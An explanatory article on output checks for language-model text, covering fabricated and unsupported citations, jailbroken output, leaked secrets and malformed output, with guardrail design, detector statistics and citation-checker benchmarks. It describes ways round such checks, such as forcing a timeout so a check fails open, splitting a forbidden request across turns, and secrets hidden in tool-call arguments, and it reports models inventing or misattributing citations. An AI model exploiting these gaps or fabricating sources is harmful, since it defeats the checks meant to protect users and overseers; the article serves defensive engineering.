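# How output checks catch fabricated citations, jailbroken text, leaked secrets and malformed output

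## What an output check does, and the four faults it looks for

An output check is a test that an application runs on text written by a large language model before the text reaches a reader or another program. The model writes by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far, and likely text can still be false, forbidden, confidential or in the wrong format. Depending on the result of the check, the application delivers the text, changes it or sends something else in its place.

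In NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, an output check is known as an *output rail*. The toolkit puts programmable checks ("guardrails", or "rails" for short) between an application and the model it calls.

An output check looks for four faults: citations to works that do not exist or do not say what the answer claims, text that a user got by tricking the model into breaking its rules (a jailbreak), leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys, and output in a format that the receiving program cannot use.

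### Where the check sits

For example, when a guest types a question into a hotel chain's booking assistant, the application adds its standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends both to the model. The model returns a draft, the output check runs, and the guest reads the result.

A developer can also put checks at other points in this sequence, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* distinguishes five kinds of rail by position. An input rail examines the guest's message before the application calls the model. A retrieval rail examines documents the application has looked up to help the model answer, and can drop an unsuitable passage. Dialog rails steer the whole conversation, for instance by keeping it on a fixed path. Execution rails check the inputs and outputs of tools, which are functions the application runs at the model's request, such as one that books a room. The output rail runs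 last, on the finished draft.

Position determines what evidence is available. An input rail cannot catch an invented citation, because at that stage nobody has invented it yet.

NVIDIA's scheme lists jailbreak protection under input rails only, and none of the 35 built-in output flows (ready-made checks that a developer switches on by name) in NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* has "jailbreak" in its name. Several of them do judge whether a response is safe, though. That is a reason to use both kinds of rail, since an output rail may catch the text produced by a jailbreak that no input rail recognised.

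Tool calls fit the scheme a little less neatly because a program receives them, but they are still model output, made up of a tool's name and a set of arguments. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes a rail for tool calls in IORails, a newer and still experimental engine for running the checks. It makes most sense to count that rail as an output check on shape.

### The four faults

All the examples that follow are inventions.

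A **fabricated citation** refers to a source that does not exist. For example, a tenant asks about a withheld deposit, and the answer cites *Harlow v. Denby Estates* (2019), a case that no court ever heard. A made-up case name looks like a real one, so a check can only detect it by consulting an outside record, such as a court database, library catalogue or publisher's index. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases in court filings. An *unsupported* citation is a related fault, in which the source exists but does not support the claim. If the tenant's case were real but concerned a parking space, the database would confirm that it exists, but someone would still have to compare the claim with the text of the judgment.

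**Jailbroken text.** A pupil asks a homework assistant for a bedtime story in which a retired burglar explains, step by step, how he opened one particular make of lock, and the model writes it. Whether this is a fault depends on the service's policy and on the conversation; the same paragraph would be acceptable in a course for locksmiths. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* gives two sample prompts for a self-check, in which the application asks a language model to judge the draft. The shorter prompt contains only the draft and a question about whether it is illegal, unethical or harmful, so the judging model has to rely on its own understanding of those words. The longer one adds the user's message and six conditions, one of which is that the response should answer the user's input. That condition can't be judged from the draft alone.

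**Leaked secret.** A developer asks a coding assistant for a sample configuration file, and the assistant returns one containing the company's live payment key. Many keys have a fixed prefix and length, so the check can find them by pattern. A password like "bluebird7" has no such pattern, so the check needs a list of the real values to compare against. It can look for a confidential system prompt the same way, since that text is also known. Personal data raises a similar problem. The filter described in *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, combines patterns with a trained model that considers the surrounding text.

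**Malformed output.** The hotel's booking program accepts a record with a city and a whole number of nights, but the model leaves out the city or writes "three" where the program needs the digit. An output check can catch either error by comparing the draft with a schema, a formal description of the fields a record must contain and the type of each. It needs nothing beyond the draft and the schema. NVIDIA's tool rail, for example, compares arguments with a schema in the JSON Schema format without another call to a model. This kind of check covers only the record's form, so a record with 30 nights in place of 3 would pass.

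Ready-made tools cover some of these faults better than others. Eight of NVIDIA's 35 output flows detect or mask personal and sensitive data, and the fact-checking flows mostly compare an answer with documents the application has already retrieved. Judging by their names, none of the flows appears to look up cited works in an outside catalogue, so a developer who wants that check will probably have to build it.

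### The verdict and the action

Every check involves two decisions. The first is the detector's verdict on whether there is a fault and, if so, where. The second is the action the application takes in response. It can *redact* the faulty span (mask it and leave the rest alone), *rewrite* the draft without the fault, *replace* the whole answer, attach a warning, or let the draft through.

It is easy to run the two together in code, and NVIDIA used to. A check could return a bare true or false, with a separate mapping to say which of the two meant "block". In the self-check, for example, the judging model answers "yes" to block a response, while the function around it returns true to allow one. Version 0.24.0 removed the mapping, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. A check now returns an explicit outcome, which NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* defines as allow, block or transform. A block carries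 no refusal message, because choosing the words is the application's business. (The separation is not complete. A "transform" outcome already contains the rewritten text, so one component has both found the fault and dealt with it.)

The same verdict can lead to different actions. NVIDIA's *PII Detection* sets up one detector, GLiNER, in two ways. The first blocks any output that contains a phone number or an e-mail address. The second replaces each detected item with a label, so that "John" becomes FIRST_NAME, and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The hallucination check in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* samples two more answers to the same question and uses a model to check whether they agree with the original. If they don't, the application either says that it doesn't know or delivers the original answer with a warning that it may be inaccurate.

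The choice depends partly on whether the fault can be removed without ruining the output. A configuration file is still useful with its key masked, but the burglar's story without the instructions doesn't give the pupil much of what he or she asked for. It also depends on who receives the output, because a program that parses a record generally can't weigh a warning as a person can. NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling* describes a setting that makes a triggered rail return a structured error, which software can handle, instead of a fixed message. OpenAI's guardrails library raises an error on a violation by default, but OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that a developer can suppress the error and handle the violation another way.

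The choice also depends on how often the detector is right.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a service produces 1,000 answers, 20 of which are faulty, and runs a detector over all of them. These counts are also invented.

| | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of answers that are faulty before any check runs, here 20 in 1,000 (2%). The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of faulty answers that the detector flags, here 18 of 20 (90%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound answers that it flags, here 49 of 980 (5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are faulty, here 18 of 67 (about 27%).

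So a detector that catches nine faults in ten and wrongly flags only one sound answer in twenty is still wrong in nearly three flags out of four. The reason is the base rate. There are 49 times as many sound answers as faulty ones, and a small share of a large number swamps a large share of a small one. With detection rate $d$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

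The same detector's precision rises to about 82% if the base rate is 20% and falls to about 3.5% if it is 0.2%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the items are faulty is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where almost none are.

Plain accuracy is worse still as a guide. A detector that never flags anything would score 98% on the answers in the table.

These numbers affect the choice of action. If the service replaces every flagged answer, it discards 49 good answers to stop 18 bad ones. That may be worthwhile for a leaked payment key, but for a doubtful citation, a warning or a second, more careful check seems better.

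### When the check itself breaks

A check can also end without a verdict, such as when the service hosting the detector times out or the judging model returns something the application cannot parse. A check that *fails closed* then blocks the draft, and one that *fails open* lets it through. In its guide to Cisco's detector, NVIDIA describes this as a choice between security and availability.

Vendors differ on what happens by default when a check fails to run. NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration* describes a setting that blocks content by default if a call to the detector fails, and Google Cloud's equivalent setting does the same. OpenAI's library instead continues as though there were no violation. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the stricter alternative, which raises an error, "Fail-Secure Mode". These terms match their use for electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock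 opens when the power fails, but a reader could wrongly take "fail-safe" to mean that unchecked text is blocked.

The drawback of failing closed is that a broken check looks like a very strict one. With NVIDIA's self-check, for example, some models reason at length before they answer and can use up the token allowance (1,024 tokens by default, a token being a short piece of text) before they give a verdict. The self-check on outputs treats an empty verdict as unsafe and blocks the draft, which may have nothing wrong with it. It helps if the application can tell a failed check from a policy refusal. IORails returns different messages for policy refusals and internal errors, so the calling program can determine when a retry is worthwhile.

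Some systems fail open unintentionally. NVIDIA says that before version 0.24.0, its toolkit could count errors in parsing a content-safety response as successful checks. If a developer misspells the name of a tool rail in the IORails configuration, the toolkit by default falls back to its older engine and runs without the tool rails, with only a line in the log to show it.

When a check breaks or times out, the system can withhold the output (fail closed) or release it unchecked (fail open), and the choice should depend on the fault. Failing closed seems clearly right for secrets, since a leaked key can't be made secret again. It is also the better default wherever an adversary is involved, because if a check fails open, anyone who can make it time out, perhaps by getting the model to write an enormous answer, can bypass it. For citations in a casual chat, releasing the answer with a note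 that it wasn't checked may serve people better than withholding it.

### Why better training is not enough, and what a check misses

Training can make all four faults rarer. But even if only one answer in ten thousand contained an invented citation, a service that gives a million answers a day would still deliver a hundred such answers. Detecting a fault may also require information that the model could not have learned in training, such as a court judgment from last week or a schema that a developer changed this morning. The average failure rate is the wrong measure for jailbreaks, because the people who write them search for prompts on which training failed.

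An output check compares only the text the application gives it with the evidence the developer has supplied. If a user splits a forbidden request into five innocent-looking questions, a check that examines one answer at a time may well pass all five.

Tool traffic is the clearest gap in the NVIDIA documentation. In IORails, a response that consists only of tool calls skips the output rails for text. If the model asks an e-mail tool to send a message whose body contains an access key, the call passes the schema check because the body is a string, and no secret detector runs. NVIDIA's guide to tool integration also warns that messages from tools skip the input rails, so unsafe content in a tool's result can reach the model. A developer can narrow the first gap by treating the arguments of a tool call as text and running the ordinary output rails over them before the tool runs. Version 0.24.0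 makes this easier by adding a function that applies the rails to a message without generating a new response.

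## Checking that a cited work exists

The difficulty of checking a citation depends mostly on what the model was allowed to cite. If the application gives the model a set of documents and lets it cite only those, a short piece of code can catch any citation from outside the set. If the model may cite any published work, the check has to search for the work, and a failed search does not prove that the citation is fabricated.

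### Citing from a supplied set

Academic search assistants such as Consensus and Undermind restrict the language model to citing papers from a supplied set. For each question, the software searches an index of papers and passes the results to the model, which uses them to write an answer (retrieval-augmented generation). Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes one way to enforce the restriction. The software labels the retrieved records R1, R2 and so on, and the model puts a label after each claim. A script then checks that every label matches a retrieved record. If any label doesn't match, the application asks the model to write the answer again. Otherwise, code adds the links and the reference list.

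If the search returned eight records and the model cites R9, the script will always catch it, because comparing labels involves no judgment. The model also can't garble a title that code copies from the stored record. But the script only checks labels, so a developer who relies on it should also search the draft for references the model has typed out in prose without a label.

Tay ran 100 references, 50 each from Consensus and Undermind, through a checking service called Scholar Sidekick. It matched 93 with confidence, though 14 of those had minor errors, mostly in the year or journal name. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay checked them by hand and found that all seven were real. Some studies appeared in the index under the title of a different version, and some records had no DOI (a permanent code that a publisher registers for an article). Others had the wrong first author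 or year, or were missing a word from the title, so that "Cite Unseen" became "Unseen".

These errors came from the index, not the model, and a label check can't remove them. The check would also pass a fake paper that was in the index, or a real one that doesn't support the claim. Tay calls the test small and informal. Finding no fabrications in 100 references is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the result suggests that fabrications are rare but doesn't rule them out. Every flag was a false alarm, as expected when there are few or no fabrications to find.

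### Looking up a reference without a supplied set

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about flood warnings and cites Okafor and Lindqvist (2021), "Thermal drift in low-cost river gauges", *Journal of Field Hydrology*, with a DOI. The paper, its authors and the journal are made up for this example. The DOI is real but belongs to a paper about trout.

**Extracting the fields.** The check has to find the reference and split it into authors, year, title, journal and DOI. This is fairly easy in a chatbot's answer and harder in a PDF, where a column or page break can cut a reference in two. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a checker called CiteTracer and compares ways of reading references from PDFs. Fixed parsing rules got the authors right in 85.6% of cases, and adding a language model raised that to 98.2%. Extraction mistakes make the later steps search for the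 wrong string.

The DOI in the example resolves, so a check that stopped there would pass the reference. The check also has to fetch the record behind the DOI and compare titles, which shows that the DOI belongs to the trout paper. This mismatch doesn't prove that the river-gauge paper is invented, because people also paste wrong DOIs into references to real papers.

**Searching.** The check now searches for the title and authors in several databases. The usual ones are Crossref, which registers DOIs, and two large open indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Others are specialised, such as DBLP for computer science and PubMed for medicine. CiteTracer starts with the searches that take the least work. It tries a cache of references it has already verified, then any links in the reference, then eight scholarly sources in parallel, and finally the open web. It stops as soon as it has enough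 evidence to judge the reference real. A fabricated reference therefore takes the most work to check, because it goes through every stage.

**Comparing.** The search will usually return something, and the check has to decide whether it is the same work. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, give a simple formula for this. Their tool scores the similarity of the title ($s_t$), authors ($s_a$) and journal ($s_j$) from 0 to 100 and combines them:

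$$S = 0.60\,s_t + 0.25\,s_a + 0.15\,s_j.$$

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". If the closest match to the river-gauge paper is a real article on thermal drift in pressure gauges, the scores might be 85 for the title, 0 for the authors and 30 for the journal. The weighted total is $51 + 0 + 4.5 = 55.5$, which means "likely hallucinated".

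The formula is easy to understand, but it weights the title heavily. A reference with a real title and the right journal has 75 points, so it needs only one correct surname in five to reach 80 and pass. When the tool can't extract any authors, it uses the title score in place of the author score. The year doesn't affect the score.

Neralla and colleagues tried the tool on 100 fabricated citations from accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. The titles were often close to real ones, with an average similarity of 62. Author names were a stronger sign of fabrication. Of the 47 references rated likely hallucinated that had authors to compare, 45 scored below 30 on that field. This suggests the formula should give more weight to authors and less to titles. The test contained no real references, so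 it doesn't measure how many of those the tool would wrongly flag.

**Reaching a verdict.** The river-gauge reference looks fabricated, since no database has the paper and its DOI belongs to something else. If the reference were instead to a regional water board's 1987 report with no DOI, the verdict after the same empty search should be "uncertain". The verdict should also be "uncertain" when a search fails to run. The tool from Neralla and colleagues doesn't always distinguish uncertain references from fabricated ones. When Semantic Scholar limits requests and returns nothing, the tool gives the reference a score of zero, the same score a blatant fake would get.

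### What fabricated references look like

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) define 14 types of faulty reference in *HALLMARK* and sort 72 documented cases from real papers into seven of them.

| Type | What is wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Plausible fabrication | Everything is invented but realistic | 40 |
| Fabricated DOI | The DOI leads nowhere | 10 |
| Chimeric title | Real authors with an invented title | 8 |
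| Near-miss title | A word or two is off, as in "Attention Is All You Want" | 5 |
| Wrong venue | A real paper with the wrong journal or conference | 4 |
| Swapped authors | A real title with someone else's authors | 3 |
| Hybrid fabrication | A real DOI with an invented title and authors | 2 |

Four more types are invented venues, placeholder authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith", future dates, and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) presented as published. The last three are details merged from several papers, author lists with names missing, and wrong claims about a preprint's version. Kim and colleagues couldn't trace any of these three to a real incident and include them as stress tests.

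The river-gauge reference is a hybrid fabrication, which is rare in this sample. More than half of the cases are plausible fabrications. A check that searches databases should catch these relatively easily, because there is no real record for it to match by mistake. They can be hard for a model working from memory to catch, since nothing about them looks wrong.

CiteTracer's scheme has 12 codes, grouped by what a person should do about the reference. Three cover correct references, including ones that differ only in formatting. Six cover errors that a database can confirm, one each for the title, authors, venue, year, identifier and minor details such as page numbers. The remaining three cover references that a program can't safely settle: authors listed under a nickname ("Kate" for "Katherine"), sources outside the academic indexes such as blog posts, and minor details that no database records.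 Li and colleagues found an average of 2.24 different errors per fabricated reference in rejected conference papers, which makes real fabrications easier to catch than test items with only one wrong field.

### How often models invent references

In an audit from early 2026, Naser asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked up the 69,557 citations they gave in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar (*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 2026). The share he counted as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

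Those figures depend heavily on how close a match has to be. Naser scored each match from 0 to 100 and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. With a threshold of 65, the range falls to 9.3% to 23.8%, and Haiku 4.5's rate drops from 56.8% to 22.8%. The lower threshold is probably more accurate, because a model with web search checked 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. Only 6.0% of the supposed hallucinations bore no resemblance to any indexed work.

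The averages may also be too low for someone who simply asks a chatbot for papers, because some of the prompts gave the model a list of real papers to choose from. When the model had to recall references itself, the rate at the strict threshold was 55.0% for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for "recent" ones, compared with about 42% across the whole data set. The rate also varied by field. It was 26.6% for language processing and AI and 50.1% for structural engineering.

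Naser tested only small and mid-sized models without web search, so the rates may not hold for stronger models or for chatbots that search. He also argues that models invent references only when asked, since none of 3,030 responses to other prompts contained a citation. But those prompts told the model not to cite anything, so the result is hard to interpret.

The rates in published work are much lower. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, summarise a study in which Zhao and colleagues analysed 111 million references. They estimated that the share of hallucinated references in 2025 ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science. Badalova and Mayr also describe an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers had at least one fabricated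 reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. Fabricated references are increasing quickly but are still rare in published papers, whereas they may not be rare in raw chatbot output.

### How accurate the checkers are

HALLMARK is a benchmark for tools that check references. It has 2,526 entries, 1,036 real and 1,490 faulty. Most of the real ones come from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty ones by altering real entries. They generated the rest by prompting models, wrote them by hand or collected them from published papers.

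The table shows results on a public portion with 1,119 entries. The models in the "memory only" rows saw the reference but had no search tools. The values in the precision columns come from applying Bayes' rule to the two measured rates.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% base rate | Precision at 20% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DOI lookup only | 0.218 | 0.043 | 9% | 56% |
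| Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory only | 0.476 | 0.050 | 16% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, memory only | 0.906 | 0.154 | 11% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, memory only | 0.916 | 0.161 | 10% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, memory only | 0.767 | 0.228 | 6% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1, memory only | 0.837 | 0.411 | 4% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, memory only | 0.911 | 0.702 | 3% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 0.967 | 0.478 | 4% | 34% |
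| bibtex-updater | 0.820 | 0.051 | 25% | 80% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 | 35% | 87% |

The last two rows involve bibtex-updater, a rule-based checker. Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper bound.

Among the independent tools, detection rates range from 21.8% to 91.6% and false-positive rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. A tool with a high detection rate can still be unreliable. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the faulty references but also flagged 70% of the real ones. Almost every model struggled most with swapped authors and near-miss titles, where the checker needs the exact details of the real paper.

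The earlier precision formula is easier to use here in the form of odds. With $b$, $d$ and $f$ again standing for the base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate, dividing the share of correct flags, $db$, by the share of false ones, $f(1-b)$, gives the odds that a flag is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{fabricated}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{real}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{d}{f}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.7, $d/f$ is $0.906/0.154$, or about 5.9, so a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by about six, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to about 6 to 49, a probability of 11%. At a base rate of 20%, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to about 6 to 4, or 60%.

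A checker's usefulness depends on how many of the references are fabricated. On 1,000 references from conference papers, 20 of them fabricated, it flags about 18 fabrications and 151 real works, so a reviewer would soon learn to ignore it. On 1,000 references straight from a chatbot, 200 of them fabricated, it flags about 181 fabrications and 123 real works, which makes its flags well worth checking. But the references that pass are less trustworthy in the second batch, where about one in 37 is fabricated, compared with about one in 400 in the first.

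Fewer than 2% of citations in most published work are fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.39% for arXiv, a preprint server, and at that rate only about 2% of the citations Opus flags would be fabricated.

The formula also shows that the base rate doesn't affect how checkers rank on precision, which depends only on $d/f$. Precision alone isn't enough to choose a checker, though, because the DOI lookup has nearly the same ratio as Opus but misses almost four-fifths of the faulty references.

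### Why a missing record is weak evidence

When GPT-5.1 could make up to five database lookups per reference, its detection rate rose from 0.837 to 0.967, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 0.411 to 0.478. Kim and colleagues also let Claude Sonnet 4.6 call bibtex-updater, and the model's false-positive rate rose to about 3.4 times the rate without tools.

Kim and colleagues trace this to how the models used the lookups. A model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, but real papers are often missing from at least one database. To test this explanation, they applied two fixed rules to the results from the same three databases. The false-positive rate was 0.73 when a reference was flagged if *any* database lacked it, and 0.05 when it was flagged only if *all* three did.

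To see how the gap can be so large, suppose each of three databases independently fails to return 35% of real papers. The chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.65^3$, or about 73%, while the chance that all three fail is $0.35^3$, or about 4%. Real failures won't be fully independent, because an obscure workshop paper is likely to be missing from every database. Still, adding databases makes the "any" rule wrongly flag more real papers and the "all" rule wrongly flag fewer. When only one database lacks the work, Kim and colleagues recommend marking the reference as uncertain and sending it to a person.

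Recent papers cause a similar problem for models that work from memory. A model can't have learned about a paper published after its training data ends (its training cutoff), and many models treat unfamiliar papers as fake. On a set that included 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of those papers. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41.1% on the older papers to 75.9% on the recent ones. Telling a model about its cutoff reduced the problem, but mostly because the model then declined to give a verdict. Databases don't fully solve the problem either, because they also lag behind new publications.

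The two newest Anthropic models did much better on recent papers, with false-positive rates of 7.3% for Opus 4.7 and 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6. It isn't clear whether they judge unfamiliar papers more carefully or had already seen these ones in training. The rates can also change over time. On the main benchmark, Opus 4.7's false-positive rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, on the same references. Rewording the prompt changed some models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. A developer therefore needs to measure the rate with the exact prompt in use and repeat the measurement from time to time.

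Kim and colleagues get their best results from a cascade that starts with an inexpensive check. The tool bibtex-updater looks up each reference and returns "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". It settles most references, and only the uncertain ones go to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can make up to five tool calls. The cascade flags any reference that neither stage can settle. Its detection rate was 0.990 and its false-positive rate was 0.037.

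Kim and colleagues caution that they developed bibtex-updater while working out the benchmark's error types, so its checks partly mirror the test and it would probably do worse on errors that nobody had anticipated. On a second set of references, the cascade's false-positive rate was 0.058. The design still makes sense because the model can't overrule a clear match. Kim and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the design works as well with a different first stage.

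Repetition across models or attempts can also suggest that a work exists, without the need for a database. Naser found that titles cited by only one of his ten models matched a real work 16.5% of the time, while titles cited by three or more matched 95.6% of the time. When one model answered the same question three times, 28.6% of the references that appeared only once were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Invented details tend to vary between attempts, while a paper that the model has learned about tends to recur. These checks probably work best for famous papers. The real works that the models cited had median citation counts in the hundreds or above, and an obscure real paper could easily appear only once.

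### Results from other tests

Li and colleagues report even better figures for CiteTracer. On 2,450 references that they made by altering real ones, it flagged 1,154 of the 1,156 hallucinated entries and 34 of the 1,023 real ones (3.3%). GPT-5.5 flagged 1,118 and 60. The two differed more on the 271 references that could not be settled from the available evidence. CiteTracer recognised all of them as uncertain, while GPT-5.5 called 174 of them hallucinated. CiteTracer sends doubtful references to one of three judging models, each with instructions for one kind of verdict. When Li and colleagues replaced these with a single general judge, CiteTracer mostly lost the ability to recognise uncertain cases.

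These results call for the same caution as the cascade's, because Li and colleagues designed the categories, the test and the tool. This gave the tool an advantage, since it uses exactly the distinctions that the test scores.

They also tested CiteTracer on fabricated citations from submissions to ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. The organisers had run an automated reference checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without review. According to Kim and colleagues, the organisers reported a significant false-positive rate. Li and colleagues collected 807 fabricated citations from 647 of the rejected submissions. CiteTracer flagged 796 of them and marked the other 11 as uncertain.

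That is a detection rate of 98.6%, but the rate would probably be lower on new papers. The set contains only citations that the conference had already caught, so any that its screening missed are absent. The 100 citations that Neralla and colleagues used have the same weakness, because GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found them with its own checker. Both sets also lack real references.

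False positives also add up across a paper. If a paper has 40 references, all genuine, and a checker's errors are independent, a checker with a false-positive rate of 0.154 has a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of them. At the cascade's rate of 0.037, the chance is still about 78%. A conference that acted on flags alone would reject most of its honest authors, so someone has to check each flag.

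A checker's results on generated references can also fail to carry over to references from actual manuscripts. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations, divided between a generated set and a manuscript set. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the generated set, but wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) in the manuscript set. The share of real references wrongly flagged rose from 17% to 47% for GPTZero and fell from 94% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

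Shi and colleagues nevertheless say that results on the two sets are consistent. Their statistical test compares only the share of fake references GPTZero caught, which was 72% in both sets. It leaves out false positives, where the sets differ most. Their own checker's false-positive rates were much steadier, at 3.8% and 5.2%. It took about 11 seconds to check ten references, compared with 47 for GPT-5.2, and either would be a noticeable wait in a live chat.

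Badalova and Mayr ran an independent test of five available tools. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems with 33.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---:|---:|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The sample is small and may be a poor test of HalRef, which is designed for papers in the style of one particular conference series. But the false-positive rates run from 28% to 75%, far above those that the developers of CiteTracer and CiteAudit report for their own tools. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to ordinary problems, such as references that the software misread from a PDF, incomplete records and databases that lacked the work. Some of these problems should affect a chatbot's output check less, because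 the check receives the model's text directly and doesn't have to read a PDF.

### When the work is real but the details are wrong

Researchers disagree about whether a citation counts as hallucinated if it gives a real paper's title and authors correctly but names the wrong conference. CiteTracer's scheme counts it as hallucinated, and does the same for a wrong year or page number if a database contradicts it. Shi and colleagues also call a reference fake when one of its main fields conflicts with the record, though they make allowances for papers that moved from a preprint server to a journal. Tay doesn't count a slightly wrong year as fabrication. Kim and colleagues include wrong venues among their 14 types, but they say conferences haven't agreed on a definition, and they publish their results by type so that others can apply their own definitions.

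How a study counts real works cited with wrong details can change which tool looks best. When Kim and colleagues treat flags on such works as false accusations, bibtex-updater by itself ranks above the cascade. The difference in counting may also explain why Hallucinator, which relies on titles and authors, caught 29 of Badalova and Mayr's 33 problem references but only 24.5% of the hallucinated entries in CiteTracer's benchmark. Two-thirds of those entries have the right title and authors but an error elsewhere. Counting the 14 minor errors in Tay's sample as fabrications would raise its fabrication rate from zero to 14%.

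It seems best for an output check to report separately whether the work exists and which details are wrong. When a citation gives the wrong venue for a real paper, a reader can still find the paper by searching for its title, and software can correct the venue from the record it matched. The river-gauge paper doesn't exist, so a reader can't find it and software has no correct version to substitute.

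Some citations match a real paper only in part. A citation of "Attention Is All You Want" with the right authors and DOI refers to a real paper but gets its title wrong. With unknown authors and no DOI, the same title could be a badly remembered paper or an invented one. If the check can't determine which, it should return "uncertain".

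## Checking that a real source supports the claim

A database lookup compares only details such as names, dates and page numbers, so a citation to a real court case passes even when the answer invents what the court decided.

### Real cases that say something else

The sanctions order in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, Illinois, 2025) shows how much an existence check can miss. The housing authority's lawyers had filed a motion challenging a $24 million verdict against it over lead paint. One case they cited, *Mack v. Anderson*, didn't exist. A lawyer at the firm had got it from ChatGPT. The lead lawyer told the court that nobody expected him to check more than 58 citations himself, and that only one of them was a problem. The opposing side then found fourteen places where the motion cited a case for a point it didn't support.

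In one of the fourteen, the motion said that the Illinois Supreme Court had affirmed a remittitur (a cut in the damages a jury awards) in *Barry v. Owens-Corning*, but the court had refused to order one. The case is real and on the right topic, so a lookup would not catch the error. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*, the lead lawyer had to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500. The firm blamed AI for only two errors in its filings, both cases that didn't exist, so people may have made the other errors, but those need the same check.

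A federal magistrate judge in New York drew finer distinctions in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (2026), in which a lawyer had to pay $2,500. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reprints much of the ruling. The table's last column is not from the ruling.

| Fault in the citation | Fabricated, according to the court? | Check that should catch it |
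|---|---|---|
| Real case that supports the point, but wrong volume or page | No | Lookup |
| Correct apart from the case name | No | Lookup |
| Real case on the same topic, holding completely misdescribed | No, but "grossly misleading" | Support check |
| No case of that name can be found | Yes | Lookup |
| Case isn't at the stated location and has nothing to do with the point | Yes | Lookup, then support check |

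By this definition the *Barry* citation isn't fabricated, although it might mislead a judge more than a wrong page number would. Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, uses three categories instead. For *Mata v. Avianca*, an early ChatGPT case from 2023, he counts ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. A perfect existence check would have caught only the ten fabricated cases.

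Unsupported citations may outnumber fabricated ones once a model can search. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave AI agents ten biomedical search tools and checked the 4,863 citations they produced. Only 0.7% led to no paper. Of the rest, a judging model rated 15.9% as the wrong paper, and a judge from a different model family rated 10.6% that way. One agent gave a roughly correct figure for a vaccine's efficacy and named the right trial, but attached the identifier of an eye study. On either estimate, citations to the wrong paper were at least 15 times as common as citations that led to no paper, though medical experts haven't yet checked the judges' ratings.

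Models can still hallucinate when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara on which models summarise documents supplied to them. In the leaderboard's table for October 2026, hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From an answer to a verdict on each claim

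Suppose a tribunal's decision, invented for this example, contains two sentences:

> The tribunal was not persuaded that the landlord had acted in bad faith. It ordered him to return the deposit because he had missed a deadline.

A chatbot tells a tenant:

> The tribunal ordered the landlord to return the deposit because he "had acted in bad faith" [R2].

Every word of the answer is in the decision, and the quotation is exact. The answer is still wrong about the reason.

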